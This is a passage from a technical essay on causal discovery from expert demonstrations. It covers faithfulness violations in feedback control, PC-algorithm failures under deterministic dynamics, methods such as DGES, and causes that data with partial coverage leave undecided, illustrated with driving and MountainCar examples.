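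This derivation does not depend on the value of k, so every gain that keeps the system stable gives zero correlation between A and Y. Faithfulness is therefore violated throughout the parameter space of this family of systems. If the disturbance is normally distributed, A and Y are also independent at any given instant, because zero correlation implies independence for jointly normal variables.

The standard theory covers only graphs without cycles, so one could object that the loop between A and Y causes the faithfulness violation. Weinberger answers this objection with the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine by opening and closing its throttle. Giving each variable a separate node at each time step removes the cycle. A brief change in the engine's load at step 0 then has a causal path to the engine's speed at step 100, but the two are uncorrelated if the governor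 works. Weinberger concludes that the measure-zero argument does not apply, because no separate paths cancel each other out.

Blom and Mooij's *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021) finds the same robustness in a bathtub with a running tap. If someone widens the drain, the outflow rises at first, but the water level then falls until outflow equals inflow again. The settled outflow is therefore independent of the drain's size for any values of the other parameters. Blom and Mooij also show that such systems can mislead causal discovery algorithms about the direction of arrows.

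### Recording changes in the action

Kennaway concludes that no method requiring faithfulness can work on such systems, but the expert's causes may still be discoverable. The equation dA/dt = −kY holds exactly at every moment, so the rate of change of the action has a correlation of −1 with the controlled variable. Whether this correlation appears in a log depends on what the log records as the action and how often.

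Suppose that an analyst logs Y and D every 0.001 seconds, and the controller then sets its next output A′. In one step the output changes by −kY × 0.001 = −0.1Y. Because A = Y − D,

A′ = A − 0.1Y = 0.9Y − D.

If the analyst treats the level A′ as the action, the full-conditional test accepts both Y and D. The disturbance is a false cause, and the weight on Y has the wrong sign. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it assumed that the record contains everything the expert uses. Here, the controller's next output depends on its present output, which is missing from the list of candidates but which Y and D together reveal. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, likewise show that a least-squares fit to data from a feedback loop can get the sign of an effect wrong.

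If the analyst treats the change A′ − A as the action, the action equals −0.1Y, and the test correctly accepts Y and rejects D.

The analyst may not know whether an expert sets the action afresh at each step or adjusts the previous one. Adding the previous action to the candidates allows for both. In this noiseless system, however, the test would then reject all the candidates, because Y = A + D means that any two of the variables determine the third. An unrecorded disturbance removes this problem. In a variant of the simulation, Kennaway split D into a recorded part and an unrecorded part with a tenth of the variance. The equation A′ = A − 0.1Y still holds, but the recorded variables no longer determine one another, so the test accepts A and Y and rejects the recorded disturbance. The unrecorded part causes no error because it affects the action only through Y.

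The log must also be precise. Good control keeps the variation in Y small. Here its standard deviation is 0.043, compared with 1 for the disturbance. If the analyst's speedometer adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, the correlation between recorded speed and the rate of change of the action weakens from −1 to about −0.4. Other variables that help reconstruct the true speed will then also pass the test. Raising the gain makes this worse because it shrinks the variation in Y further.

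The sampling interval matters because the action's change over an interval depends on the error throughout that interval, while the log has only the error at its start. In Kennaway's simulation the error varies on a scale of about a second, so intervals must be much shorter than that. With one line per second, the next output A′ is almost independent of the current state. The change in the action is

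A′ − A = A′ − Y + D,

so the test accepts D as a cause even though the analyst recorded changes. Y hardly matters, because its variation is tiny next to that of A′. Kennaway makes a related point about a capacitor, where the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. When the samples are too far apart, readings of the two become almost independent, although one determines the other.

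Records of settled states contain even less about the policy. Desai and colleagues consider a system with state x, control input u and disturbance d, where

dx/dt = −ax + bu + d.

Under a controller that integrates its error, x settles at the target r and u settles at (ar − d)/b. Neither value depends on the controller's gains, so two controllers that react very differently leave identical settled records. A proportional controller, with u = k_p(r − x), instead settles at

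x = (bk_p r + d)/(a + bk_p).

This leaves a lasting error that depends on the gain k_p. A less perfect expert is easier to learn about.

Weinberger argues that such failures of faithfulness do not threaten causal inference as long as analysts use a dynamic model for short time scales and an equilibrium model for long ones. On that view, a brief change in load is not a cause of the engine's long-run speed. This is a good answer to the question of what determines the settled state. But the expert policy operates from moment to moment, and an equilibrium model does not show which variables the policy depends on.

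### Near-violations and sample size

Even when faithfulness holds, a very weak dependence looks like independence in finite records. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) therefore defines a stronger assumption for linear models with normally distributed noise. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful if every partial correlation (the correlation that remains after adjusting for other variables) is larger than λ in absolute value unless d-separation forces it to be zero. With a fixed number of variables and n independent samples, an analyst needs a λ of roughly 1/√n.

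The surfaces in the cube now become slabs whose thickness depends on λ, so they have volume. Uhler and colleagues measured this volume using random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The share of cases with at least one near-violation was almost 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. By the 1/√n rule, these thresholds correspond to about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples.

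They also proved that the near-violating share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^m, where m depends on the graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, this bound is 9 percent if the links form a tree (m = 9), 37 percent if they form a ring (m = 46), and more than 99.99 percent if two variables are each linked to all of the other eight (m = 1,032). More routes between variables mean more ways for effects to nearly cancel.

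These figures apply to an analyst who doesn't know the order of the variables and has to test many conditioning sets. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order is known, the analyst only has to check whether each weight is zero, and faithfulness is no longer an issue. Timestamps supply that order for arrows into the action. If an action has two causes with weights drawn in the same way, the probability that either weight is within 0.01 of zero is only about 2 percent.

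A cause's weight is still hard to estimate when the cause varies little. In a linear regression, the standard error of the estimated weight is about σ/(s√n), where n is the number of samples, σ is the standard deviation of the policy noise, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the cause that the other variables don't predict. If s is ten times smaller, the analyst needs a hundred times as many samples for the same precision. Skilled control can make s very small because it suppresses variation in the variable the expert is watching.

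The same difficulty limits the guarantees a method can offer. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each possible system, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size also controls the error for all systems at once, leaving aside effects below some chosen size. An analyst can know in advance how much data is enough only if the procedure is uniformly consistent. James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that the Markov condition and faithfulness are not enough for uniform consistency, and *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) notes that this holds even without hidden common causes. The proof uses the fact that two systems can have substantially different causal effects but almost identical distributions.

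Zhang and Spirtes restrict this impossibility to cases where the time order is unknown or there may be hidden common causes. Timestamps give the order, but an analyst of demonstrations still has to assume that there is no hidden common cause and that s has some minimum value. If s can be arbitrarily small, the formula above shows that no single sample size is enough.

Zhang and Spirtes recover uniform consistency by assuming λ-strong-faithfulness for some fixed λ. They also propose a milder condition, that each partial correlation between two variables is at least some fraction k of the direct effect between them, so a small correlation implies a small effect. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) describes a further relaxation that applies the bound only within triangles of linked variables, but leaves more arrows undirected. Neither version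 helps with Kennaway's controller, where strong direct effects come with almost no correlation.

### Recent attempts to weaken the assumption

Several recent papers propose alternatives to faithfulness. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, compare faithfulness with covariance-faithfulness, under which a partial correlation is zero exactly when the graph has the matching d-separation. They prove that neither condition implies the other. In one of their examples, one variable affects another only by flipping the sign of a fair ±1 coin, much like the XOR input that no experiment could reveal. The resulting distribution is unfaithful but covariance-faithful. They argue that the measure-zero argument supports both conditions equally, because it was originally made for linear models with normal noise, where the two coincide. Covariance-faithfulness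 would let some algorithms handle nonlinear systems, but Kennaway's controller violates it too, because some of its causally connected variables are uncorrelated.

Another approach is to choose the graph with the fewest arrows that satisfies the Markov condition. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026), the assumption that this graph is the true one is strictly weaker than faithfulness when there are no hidden variables, but may not be when there are.

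Hidden variables can also produce near-violations without any tuning. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical paper on nonlinear systems, describes predators that suppress their prey's growth in one ecological phase and have the opposite association with it in another. If the phases last equally long and nobody records them, predator numbers and prey growth look almost independent. Similarly, a cue that makes a driver steer left on some roads and right on others could look almost independent of steering. If the log includes the type of road, the full-conditional test can recover the cue.

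Hourican and Quax (2026), in *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, allow causes that are informative only in combination. In their main example, the outcome is the XOR of two fair yes-or-no causes, occasionally flipped by noise. Neither cause predicts the outcome alone, so methods that test variables one at a time discard both. They changed a search algorithm at two stages, the early removal of candidates and the later pruning of links. In 20 datasets of 10,000 samples each, neither change alone ever recovered both causes. The two changes together did so every time, but they also added false links.

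Their second method keeps every graph that satisfies the weaker assumptions. In one condition with a weaker signal, it retained all the valid graphs in 48 of 50 datasets, while a method that first committed to one set of links did so in none. But the searches become slow with more variables, and all 400 runs with twelve or twenty variables were stopped before they finished.

Much of that work addresses an ambiguity that timestamps remove. Without a time order, any of the three variables in the example could be the effect of the other two. Hourican and Quax point out that if X and Y come first, only the true graph is left. The full-conditional test then finds both causes with one test each. Weaker faithfulness assumptions are more useful when the demonstrations provide too little data to hold every other variable fixed, and in that case the false links are a real problem.

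## Why standard causal discovery fails when the dynamics are deterministic

Deterministic dynamics violate faithfulness more simply than skilled control, which does so by suppressing variation. An environment is deterministic if the last state and action fix the next state. Many simulators and video games are deterministic, and so are parts of the physical world, such as a wall that stays in place. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, de Haan and colleagues argue that such dynamics rule out passive causal discovery in many realistic imitation problems. Their example is the PC algorithm, which they call arguably the most widely used method for finding causal graphs in passive data.

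### The PC algorithm on a set of demonstrations

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published the PC algorithm, named after their first names, in 1991. According to *Discovering Causal Relationships Between Time Series With Spatial Structure* (2025), it was the first algorithm based on independence tests that could handle more than a few variables and would find the right answer given enough data. When PC is applied to demonstrations, the variables are the action, the current state variables and, if the analyst chooses, the states and actions of earlier steps. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes essentially the following procedure.

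1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent.
3. For each pair still linked, look for a neighbour (a variable still linked to one of the two) that makes the pair independent once it is known. If there is one, delete the link and note the neighbour. Then try sets of two neighbours, sets of three, and so on until no pair has enough neighbours left.
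4. Find every W that has links to both X and Y where X and Y have no link to each other. If W was not in the set that separated X from Y, it is a common effect, so point both arrows at W.
5. Orient any other link for which one direction would create a cycle or a new common effect.

Timestamps already settle the direction of the action's links, so steps 4 and 5 matter little here.

In the earlier example of the driver who errs once in 100 steps, the variables are the pedestrian, the brake light and the action. All three are correlated, so step 2 deletes nothing. The light and the action are independent given the pedestrian, so PC deletes their link in step 3. The other two links remain, which correctly leaves the pedestrian as the only variable linked to the action.

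PC relies on the Markov condition, faithfulness, the absence of hidden common causes and correct test results. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) adds that in a finite sample, the order of the variables can change the graph. The PC-stable variant removes this dependence by fixing each variable's list of neighbours before each round of tests.

Faithfulness matters because a single independence is enough to delete a link. The full-conditional test checks whether the action and X_i are independent given one conditioning set, whereas PC tries many sets and stops at the first that makes them independent. If any set it tries determines the value of X_i, PC deletes the link even when X_i is a cause.

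*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows this failure on a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. Given X, Y is constant, so Y and Z are conditionally independent and the PC algorithm deletes the link between them. PC also correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. Z is left with no links, although it depends on both X and Y. Demonstrations have the same structure if X is the past, Y is the current state and Z is the expert's action.

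The measure-zero argument gives little reason to assume faithfulness here, because variables with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are common in practice and frequently violate it (*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, 2026).

### The MountainCar test

De Haan and colleagues looked for this failure in MountainCar, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The imitator's state variables were the car's position and velocity, which cause the expert's action, and the previous action, which is a nuisance variable.

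They write Z for the state and action recorded at the previous step. Because Z influences all the current state variables, it can make a nuisance variable correlate with the action. Their test therefore counts X_i as a cause exactly when X_i still gives information about the action once Z is known. They measure this as mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

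| State variable | Role | Bits about the action | Bits about the action, given Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second | Cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Third (previous action) | Nuisance | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The unconditional figures do not identify the causes, because the nuisance variable scores higher than one actual cause. Conditioning on Z removes almost all the information, which would imply that none of the three variables is a cause.

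The last column contains no evidence about the expert. The previous action is part of Z, so it cannot add anything to Z, and the true value in the bottom row is zero. The 0.027 bits there must be estimation error, and the values for the two causes are even smaller.

The true conditional dependences are also zero. If X_i = f(Z), then X_i is constant once Z is fixed, and a constant is independent of everything. This holds for any expert policy, even one that copies X_i. More data would only bring the estimates closer to zero.

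The conclusion that the action has no causes also contradicts the first column. If neither the current state nor the past influenced the action, and no hidden common cause linked them, the Markov condition would make the action independent of the state. But one state variable carries 0.707 bits of information about the action. An analyst can therefore detect this failure from the passive data without knowing the true causes.

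The same test works when the environment is random enough. Suppose again that a pedestrian's presence carries over with probability 0.9 and the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way. The past then leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is there now, and the action removes all of it. The test correctly gives 0.469 bits for the pedestrian and none for the light. If the probability is 0.99, the pedestrian's score falls to 0.081 bits, only three times the estimation error in the MountainCar table. The test can therefore fail in practice even when the dynamics are not fully deterministic.

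Randomness can also lead this test to accept a false cause. Suppose a camera and a radar both register a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, and the driver uses only the camera. Neither reading was predictable from the past, so both carry new information about the braking, and the test accepts both. De Haan and colleagues' causal graph excludes this case because the variables of a single state in that graph share no source of randomness apart from Z. The full-conditional test would not accept the radar, since it also holds the camera reading fixed.

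### Goals and scenery that never change

De Haan and colleagues also describe two common kinds of deterministic variable: unchanging elements of a camera image, such as the frame of the car, and the goal of a task, which must be included in the state at every step. The present value of each is a copy of the previous one, so the test given Z rejects both as causes.

Rejection happens to be correct for the frame of the car, but it is badly wrong for the goal. A taxi driver's destination affects the turn at almost every junction, but once the analyst knows the destination recorded a moment ago, the current entry adds no information.

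Different trips have different destinations, so an analyst can compare trips that pass through the same junction in the same traffic and see whether the driver turns differently. The full-conditional test makes this comparison and accepts the destination as a cause. But if the frame of the car looks the same in every image, comparing the recorded images can't show whether the frame affects the driver's actions.

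### A cycle in which the past fixes everything

De Haan and colleagues conclude that deterministic transitions make "passive causal discovery inapplicable" and that the analyst must intervene. They consider such transitions very common in realistic settings. A small example shows that their conclusion is too strong.

A driver practises on a test track where a dummy pedestrian moves in and out of the road on a timer. The cycle has four phases, one per time step, and the dummy is in the road only in phases 0 and 1. The driver brakes exactly when the dummy is in the road, and the brake light shows whether the driver braked at the previous time step.

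| Phase | Dummy in the way | Light | Driver's action | Light one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Off | Brakes | Off |
| 1 | Yes | On | Brakes | Off |
| 2 | No | On | Drives on | On |
| 3 | No | Off | Drives on | On |

Each phase has its own combination of dummy and light, so the previous state determines the previous phase and hence the current one. Given the past, neither the dummy nor the light adds information about the action, so the test conditioned on Z gives 0 bits for both, as it did in MountainCar.

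The full-conditional test uses only the current state. In the two phases with the light on, the driver brakes in one and drives on in the other, and the dummy's position distinguishes them. The same is true with the light off, so the dummy carries 1 bit of information about the action given the light. The driver always brakes in the two phases with the dummy in the way and never brakes in the other two, so the light carries 0 bits given the dummy. The test therefore accepts the dummy as a cause and rejects the light.

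Both tests have the same deterministic dynamics and differ only in the conditioning set. De Haan and colleagues condition on Z because it affects several state variables at once, but the current state can block the same paths. If the expert reads only the current state, every path from the past to the action goes through one of the action's current causes, and conditioning on those causes blocks it. The proofs for the full-conditional test don't assume random dynamics, but they do require that the right combinations of current values occur, and here all four do.

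PC's result depends just as much on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst includes only the dummy, the light and the action, step 2 deletes both of the light's links, because the light is independent of the other two over the full cycle. This leaves the link between the dummy and the action, which is the right answer.

Suppose the analyst also adds the previous step's dummy and light. The earlier light is always the opposite of the current action, as the table shows. The action, the dummy and the earlier light therefore carry the same information, so conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. PC-stable deletes all three links and leaves the action with no causes. The original PC deletes the first two links it tests but keeps the third, because no neighbour is left to condition on. Depending on the order of the tests, it may identify the dummy, the earlier light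 or nothing as the cause of the action. This dependence on order persists even with unlimited data, unlike the order effects that Ni describes.

### Memory or the current state

Excluding the past from the candidate causes solves the problem only if the expert ignores the past. Otherwise, the four-phase record has a second explanation. A driver who never looked at the road, and braked whenever the light had been off one step earlier, would produce the same record, so an observer could not tell the two drivers apart even after a thousand cycles.

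The 0 bits in de Haan and colleagues' test can reasonably be taken to mean that, when the past is among the candidates, the current variables are dispensable for predicting the action, because an expert with memory could have used earlier variables instead. But a dispensable variable can still be a cause. Every time PC deletes a link, it infers that a dispensable variable is not a cause, which would be justified if faithfulness held.

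When the driver makes an error, the light is in the wrong state one step later, and the light rule and the dummy rule predict different actions. If the driver still follows the dummy then, the analyst can discard the light rule. But the errors do not affect the dummy's timer, so "brake if the dummy was out of the way two steps ago" still fits the record exactly as well as "brake if the dummy is in the way now".

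*Mask2Cause* (2026), which proposes a neural network method for time series, gives a similar example. Variable Z copies X with a delay of one step, and Y follows Z with a further delay and some noise. The value of Z one step ago is the value of X two steps ago, so X predicts Y exactly as well as Z does, and an optimiser cannot distinguish X → Z → Y from a graph with a direct arrow from X to Y. Distinguishing them would require noise in the copy as well as in Y. The paper assumes that no variable is an exact function of others.

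Whether an analyst can rule out memory depends on the expert. The MountainCar expert is a network that receives only the current position and velocity and has no access to the past, so an analyst who knows this can safely drop Z. In the same paper's Atari games, each state consists of two consecutive frames, so the state itself includes a short memory. Human drivers remember what they saw in the mirror, and an analyst can't tell from a log how far back that memory goes.

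Many time-series methods put the past back in by design. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, counts X as a cause of Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) gives a deterministic system in which this reasoning goes wrong:

X_t = 3.9 X_{t−1}(1 − X_{t−1})
Y_t = 3.7 Y_{t−1}(1 − Y_{t−1} − 0.2 X_{t−1})

X affects Y, and Y has no effect on X. Solving the second equation for X gives

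X_{t−1} = 5(1 − Y_{t−1} − Y_t / (3.7 Y_{t−1})).

Two successive values of Y are thus enough to compute X, and the first equation then gives all later values of X. Knowing X therefore doesn't improve a prediction of Y made from Y's own history, so Granger's criterion misses the effect of X on Y. On the test track, the driver's action is always the opposite of the action two steps before, so the dummy is likewise redundant given the history of actions.

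*One Thing Leads to Another* describes an alternative called cross mapping, which makes use of this. If X drives Y in a deterministic system, then under certain conditions an analyst can reconstruct X from the history of Y, so a successful reconstruction is evidence that X drives Y. Cross mapping would not help on the test track, because an analyst could reconstruct the brake light from the history of the driver's actions just as well as the dummy's position, since the light is a copy of the last action.

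### Algorithms that allow for deterministic relations

Researchers have known since at least 1990 that deterministic arrows create extra independences. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) reviews two early responses. One is D-separation, with a capital D, a stricter version of the graphical rule that accounts for deterministic arrows. Applied to the correct graph for MountainCar, it predicts 0 bits given Z, so the result no longer counts against the true causes. The other is to remove deterministic variables from the graph. In demonstrations, removing the current state because the past determines it would discard the causes, while removing the past would assume that the expert doesn't rely on memory.

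Later work adapted the search algorithms. Glymour proposed a version of PC in 2007 that conditions on only some of the variables, and *PCD*, in the free causal discovery package Tetrad, implements a variant for variables that are sums, ratios or duplicates of others. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues (2014), in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, combine independence tests with a greedy search, with applications such as nuclear safety in mind, where missing a dependence is serious. Their method detects deterministic variables by calculating how much uncertainty remains about one variable once others are known, as *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) explains. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, object that none of these methods guarantees the right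 graph.

Li and colleagues' method, DGES, has three phases. The first finds the smallest groups of variables in which one is an exact function of the rest, such as height, weight and body mass index. The second is a greedy search that adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. This search ignores any independence that arises only because the conditioning set fixes one of the two variables, which avoids removing true arrows but leaves superfluous ones. The third phase searches exhaustively over the deterministic groups and their neighbours for the graph with the fewest arrows that still satisfies the Markov condition.

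Suppose a log contains a driver's own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the closing speed, the difference between them. If the driver brakes according to the closing speed, with some noise, DGES picks the closing speed because one arrow from it explains the braking, while using the other two variables instead would take two arrows. If the driver instead used the closing speed and their own speed separately, any two of the three variables would fit equally well, with one arrow from each.

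Li and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. It guarantees that a noisy variable's links can be recovered, up to the usual ambiguity about direction, only if fewer than n − 1 of its causes are in a deterministic group of n variables. The theorem also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that determinism is the only source of unfaithfulness and that the true graph is the sparsest possible.

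These conditions exclude much of what an analyst of demonstrations would need. On the test track, the dummy and the earlier light form a group of two, so the theorem holds only if neither is a cause. In MountainCar, away from the ends of the track, the current position equals the previous position plus the current velocity. These three variables form a group, and the expert uses two of them. An expert that compared two successive positions would fit the demonstrations as well as one that read the velocity directly, so the guarantee fails again if the analyst allows for memory. If a policy has no noise, the action also belongs to a deterministic group. The theorem doesn't cover links inside such groups, although the full-conditional test can easily handle a noiseless policy.

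In simulations, Li and colleagues scored only the links the theorem is meant to cover. DGES and an exhaustive search over the whole graph generally did better than ordinary greedy search and Glymour's version of PC. DGES's running time also grew much more slowly than that of the exhaustive search.

A test on US census data compared DGES with PC on five variables: age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income, which is annual income times a constant. PC linked the two incomes only to each other. DGES improved on this by linking annual income to occupation, and adjusted income to age and sex. But the two incomes contain identical information, so an analyst cannot tell from the data which of them belongs with occupation and which with age, only that income, in one form or the other, is linked to these variables. For a driver, the equivalent result would be a group of interchangeable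 cues, which is still useful if the analyst reports the group as a whole.

The free Python library causal-learn now includes the method as *DGES*. According to its documentation, *DGES* skips the third phase by default, so users who keep the default should expect superfluous arrows.

Identifying arrows inside a deterministic group requires stronger assumptions. Li and colleagues cite *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, which assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. *Discovering Mechanistic Causality from Time Series* (2025) addresses linear, fully deterministic systems whose rules stay the same over time. Its test checks whether, after a short initial stretch of data, the future course of one variable uniquely determines that of the other. This requires recordings varied enough to reveal every trajectory the system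 could follow. An expert who repeats a task well tends to produce the same few trajectories, and the test track produces only one.

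## What partial coverage leaves undetermined

A driver who repeats one lap of a test track visits the same four states no matter how long the practice lasts. Ordinary driving records cover more states but still leave many out. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 1,048,576 possible states, while ten hours of driving, logged ten times a second, produces 360,000 entries. Even if no state repeated, the log would contain only about a third of the possible states.

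The demonstrations determine the expert's policy only in the states that occur. The probability of a recorded run is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability of the action in the current state and the probability of the next state given that state and action. If a second policy matches the expert's in every visited state but acts entirely differently elsewhere, every run the expert could produce has the same probability under both policies, because all the factors are the same. Those probabilities already add up to 1, so the second policy never leaves the visited states either. The two policies therefore produce the same records equally often, and no statistical method can use those records to distinguish them.

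An imitator that drifts into states the expert never visits gets no guidance from the demonstrations. In those states, the density ratio, which is the learner's visit frequency divided by the expert's, is infinite.

### Constant variables, tied variables and missing combinations

The full-conditional test misses causes that never vary in the data. Suppose a car's oil-pressure lamp stayed off during a whole year of driving. The driver would have pulled over at once if it had lit, so the lamp is a cause of the driver's actions, but the log contains no step with the lamp on to compare with the rest. An analyst can easily find such gaps by listing every column that holds a single value, and can then report that the data contain no evidence about those columns.

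Other causes vary, but their values are determined by other variables in the record. In the simplest case, one variable is a copy of another. Some data formats also create this dependence. Traffic lights often enter a log as three yes-or-no columns for red, amber and green, exactly one of which is 1. Any two columns then determine the third, so the full-conditional test rejects all three as causes, even for a driver who stops at every red light. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (Bhaduri, Ma and Janson, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. Laboratories usually record gut microbes as shares that add up to one. If one microbe's share affects the risk of bowel cancer, the other shares together predict the cancer equally well, because they determine that microbe's share.

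A common remedy is to drop one column, but the result depends on which one. The test correctly accepts red and rejects green if the amber column is dropped, but if the red column is dropped, it wrongly accepts amber and green, neither of which affects the driver.

Bhaduri and colleagues instead test variables in pairs. For the traffic light, red and amber together add information about braking once green is known, and so do red and green once amber is known. Amber and green add nothing once red is known, so red is the only variable for which both pairs add information. This answer is sensible but relies on a preference for short explanations, which they defend as the principle of parsimony. A driver who can't see the red lamp because of low sun, and who stops whenever amber and green are both off, would produce the same record.

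The hardest gap to notice involves a variable that varies freely and independently of everything else. Suppose the driver checks the engine temperature gauge only when the oil lamp is lit. The log has thousands of gauge readings, all with the lamp off, and the driver ignored every one. The test rejects the gauge as a cause, and more driving of the same kind would only make that rejection seem better supported. In the data, the gauge looks just like a variable the driver never uses. The only sign of the gap is in the lamp's column, which shows the lamp off at every gauge reading.

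### What every explanation has in common

A record with ties can have several minimal sufficient sets. Each predicts the action as well as the full state does, and removing any variable from it would make the prediction worse. The traffic light has two such sets, {red} and {amber, green}. Wang and Wang (2017), in *Causal Inference in Degenerate Systems*, call a system degenerate when it has more than one. The demonstrations still determine something about the causes, as the following result shows.

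As before, we assume that the record contains every state variable the expert uses and that the policy noise is independent of the state. The true set of causes S then contains at least one minimal sufficient set, whatever the coverage.

1. S is sufficient. In every visited state the probability of an action is q(a; x_S), so once the causes are known, the other variables add nothing.
2. Any set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient. This follows from a rule called weak union, which Boege lists among the laws that hold for every probability distribution: if A ⊥ (U, W) | M, then A ⊥ W | (M, U). Wang and Wang use it in the same way.
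3. If S can lose a variable and stay sufficient, remove that variable, and repeat until no single variable can go. The remaining set has no smaller sufficient subset, because by step 2 such a subset would have allowed another removal. It is therefore a minimal sufficient set inside S.

A variable that belongs to every minimal sufficient set must then be in S, so it is a cause. The full-conditional test accepts exactly these variables. As shown earlier, the test accepts the variables that belong to every sufficient set, and a variable in every minimal sufficient set is in every sufficient set because each sufficient set contains a minimal one.

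The data cannot narrow down the minimal sets any further, because each could be the true set of causes. Let M be a minimal sufficient set, and imagine an expert who reads only M. When the values of M match a combination in the record, this expert takes each action with the probability observed for that combination. Otherwise, the expert always takes the same fixed action. Such an expert would produce the same demonstrations. The causes of this expert's actions lie inside M, and by the result above they form a sufficient set, so they must be all of M. A variable that belongs to some minimal sets but not others is therefore undecided at any sample size, because the record is perfectly consistent with both an expert who uses it and one who doesn't. Wang and Wang suggest reporting such variables as "potential causes".

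A variable in none of the minimal sets may still be a cause elsewhere, as the temperature gauge is. In principle, a single missing state is enough to prevent an analyst from ruling out such a variable. Suppose that one state u never occurs, and that the imagined expert's probability of braking in u differs from the probability in every state one variable away. Changing any variable from its value in u then changes the distribution of the action, so every variable in the record meets the definition of a cause. The demonstrations stay the same because they do not include u.

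Ruling out a cause therefore takes full coverage or a further assumption about the policy. Real experts often behave differently in exceptional states, and pilots and doctors train to do so, though few people would take seriously an expert whose whole policy hinges on one state in a million. One assumption that would help is that a variable's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. An analyst who has seen the gauge vary with no effect could then conclude that it never has one, but would be wrong about this driver.

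*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) applies the same reasoning to black-box models, treating the model as the expert and its predictions as the actions. Chen and Bhatia prove that, with full coverage, the full-conditional test finds exactly the model's direct causes. Because that test needs so much data, they also offer an alternative assumption, weak faithfulness, under which the output depends on each direct cause whatever other inputs one holds fixed. In simulations with 100 variables and 100,000 samples, the search methods they tested under this assumption averaged 93 to 97 percent accuracy with seven direct causes and 85 to 90 percent with ten. But a cause with an exact copy in the record is independent of the output once the copy is known, so weak faithfulness excludes such ties, and an analyst who adopts it has assumed that no variable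 is undecided.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, sort predictive variables similarly. They call a variable indispensable if it belongs to every solution and replaceable if it belongs to only some. The rest are redundant if they carry information in some context and irrelevant if they carry none. They equate the indispensable variables with those the full-conditional test accepts, but this doesn't always hold because they define a solution as a set of the smallest possible size. For the traffic light, the only smallest set is {red}, so red is indispensable even though the test rejects it. The definition and the test agree only if {amber, green} also counts as a solution. The labels describe prediction within the data, so an "irrelevant" variable can be a cause in states that the data omit.

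### A pedestrian, an alert and a moving car

The simplest undecided case needs three yes-or-no variables. P shows whether a pedestrian is in the way, V whether the car is moving, and L whether a dashboard alert is lit. This alert is not the brake light of the earlier examples. It comes on whenever the car's sensors detect a pedestrian, and in the record it is always right, so L = P. The driver brakes when there is a pedestrian and the car is moving:

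A = P AND V.

Only four of the eight possible states occur.

| Pedestrian (P) | Alert (L) | Car moving (V) | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | No | Does not brake |
| No | Off | Yes | Does not brake |
| Yes | On | No | Does not brake |
| Yes | On | Yes | Brakes |

The last two rows differ only in V, and the driver's action differs too, so the test accepts V. No two rows differ only in P or only in L, so it rejects both. The minimal sufficient sets are {P, V} and {L, V}. V alone is not sufficient because it does not show whether anyone is in the road, and P and L are not sufficient, even together, because they do not show whether the car is moving. V is certainly a cause because it belongs to both minimal sets, while P and L are undecided because each belongs to only one.

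In the four missing states, the pedestrian and the alert disagree. A driver who makes no random errors either brakes or doesn't in each, so 2⁴ = 16 policies fit the record perfectly. All sixteen use V. One combines it with P alone, one with L alone, and the other fourteen with both. The fourteen include braking if either the pedestrian or the alert is present, as a cautious driver might, and braking only if both are.

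The fourteen-to-one ratio is not evidence that the driver uses all three variables, since it comes only from counting the ways to fill in four blanks. A false alarm or a missed pedestrian while the car is moving would settle the question, as would knowledge from outside the record. For example, if the driver's car has no alert and an engineer computed the L column afterwards, the analyst can drop L from the candidates, and the test then accepts P and V.

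Ties can also occur without exact copies. Peters constructs a continuous example in which one variable lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and a second equals the first plus an error of at most 0.3. The outcome depends only on the second variable's sign and some noise. Neither variable determines the other, but they always have the same sign, so once one is known, the other doesn't help predict the outcome. Two different causal graphs fit the data, and Peters knew of no method for choosing the right one from the data alone.

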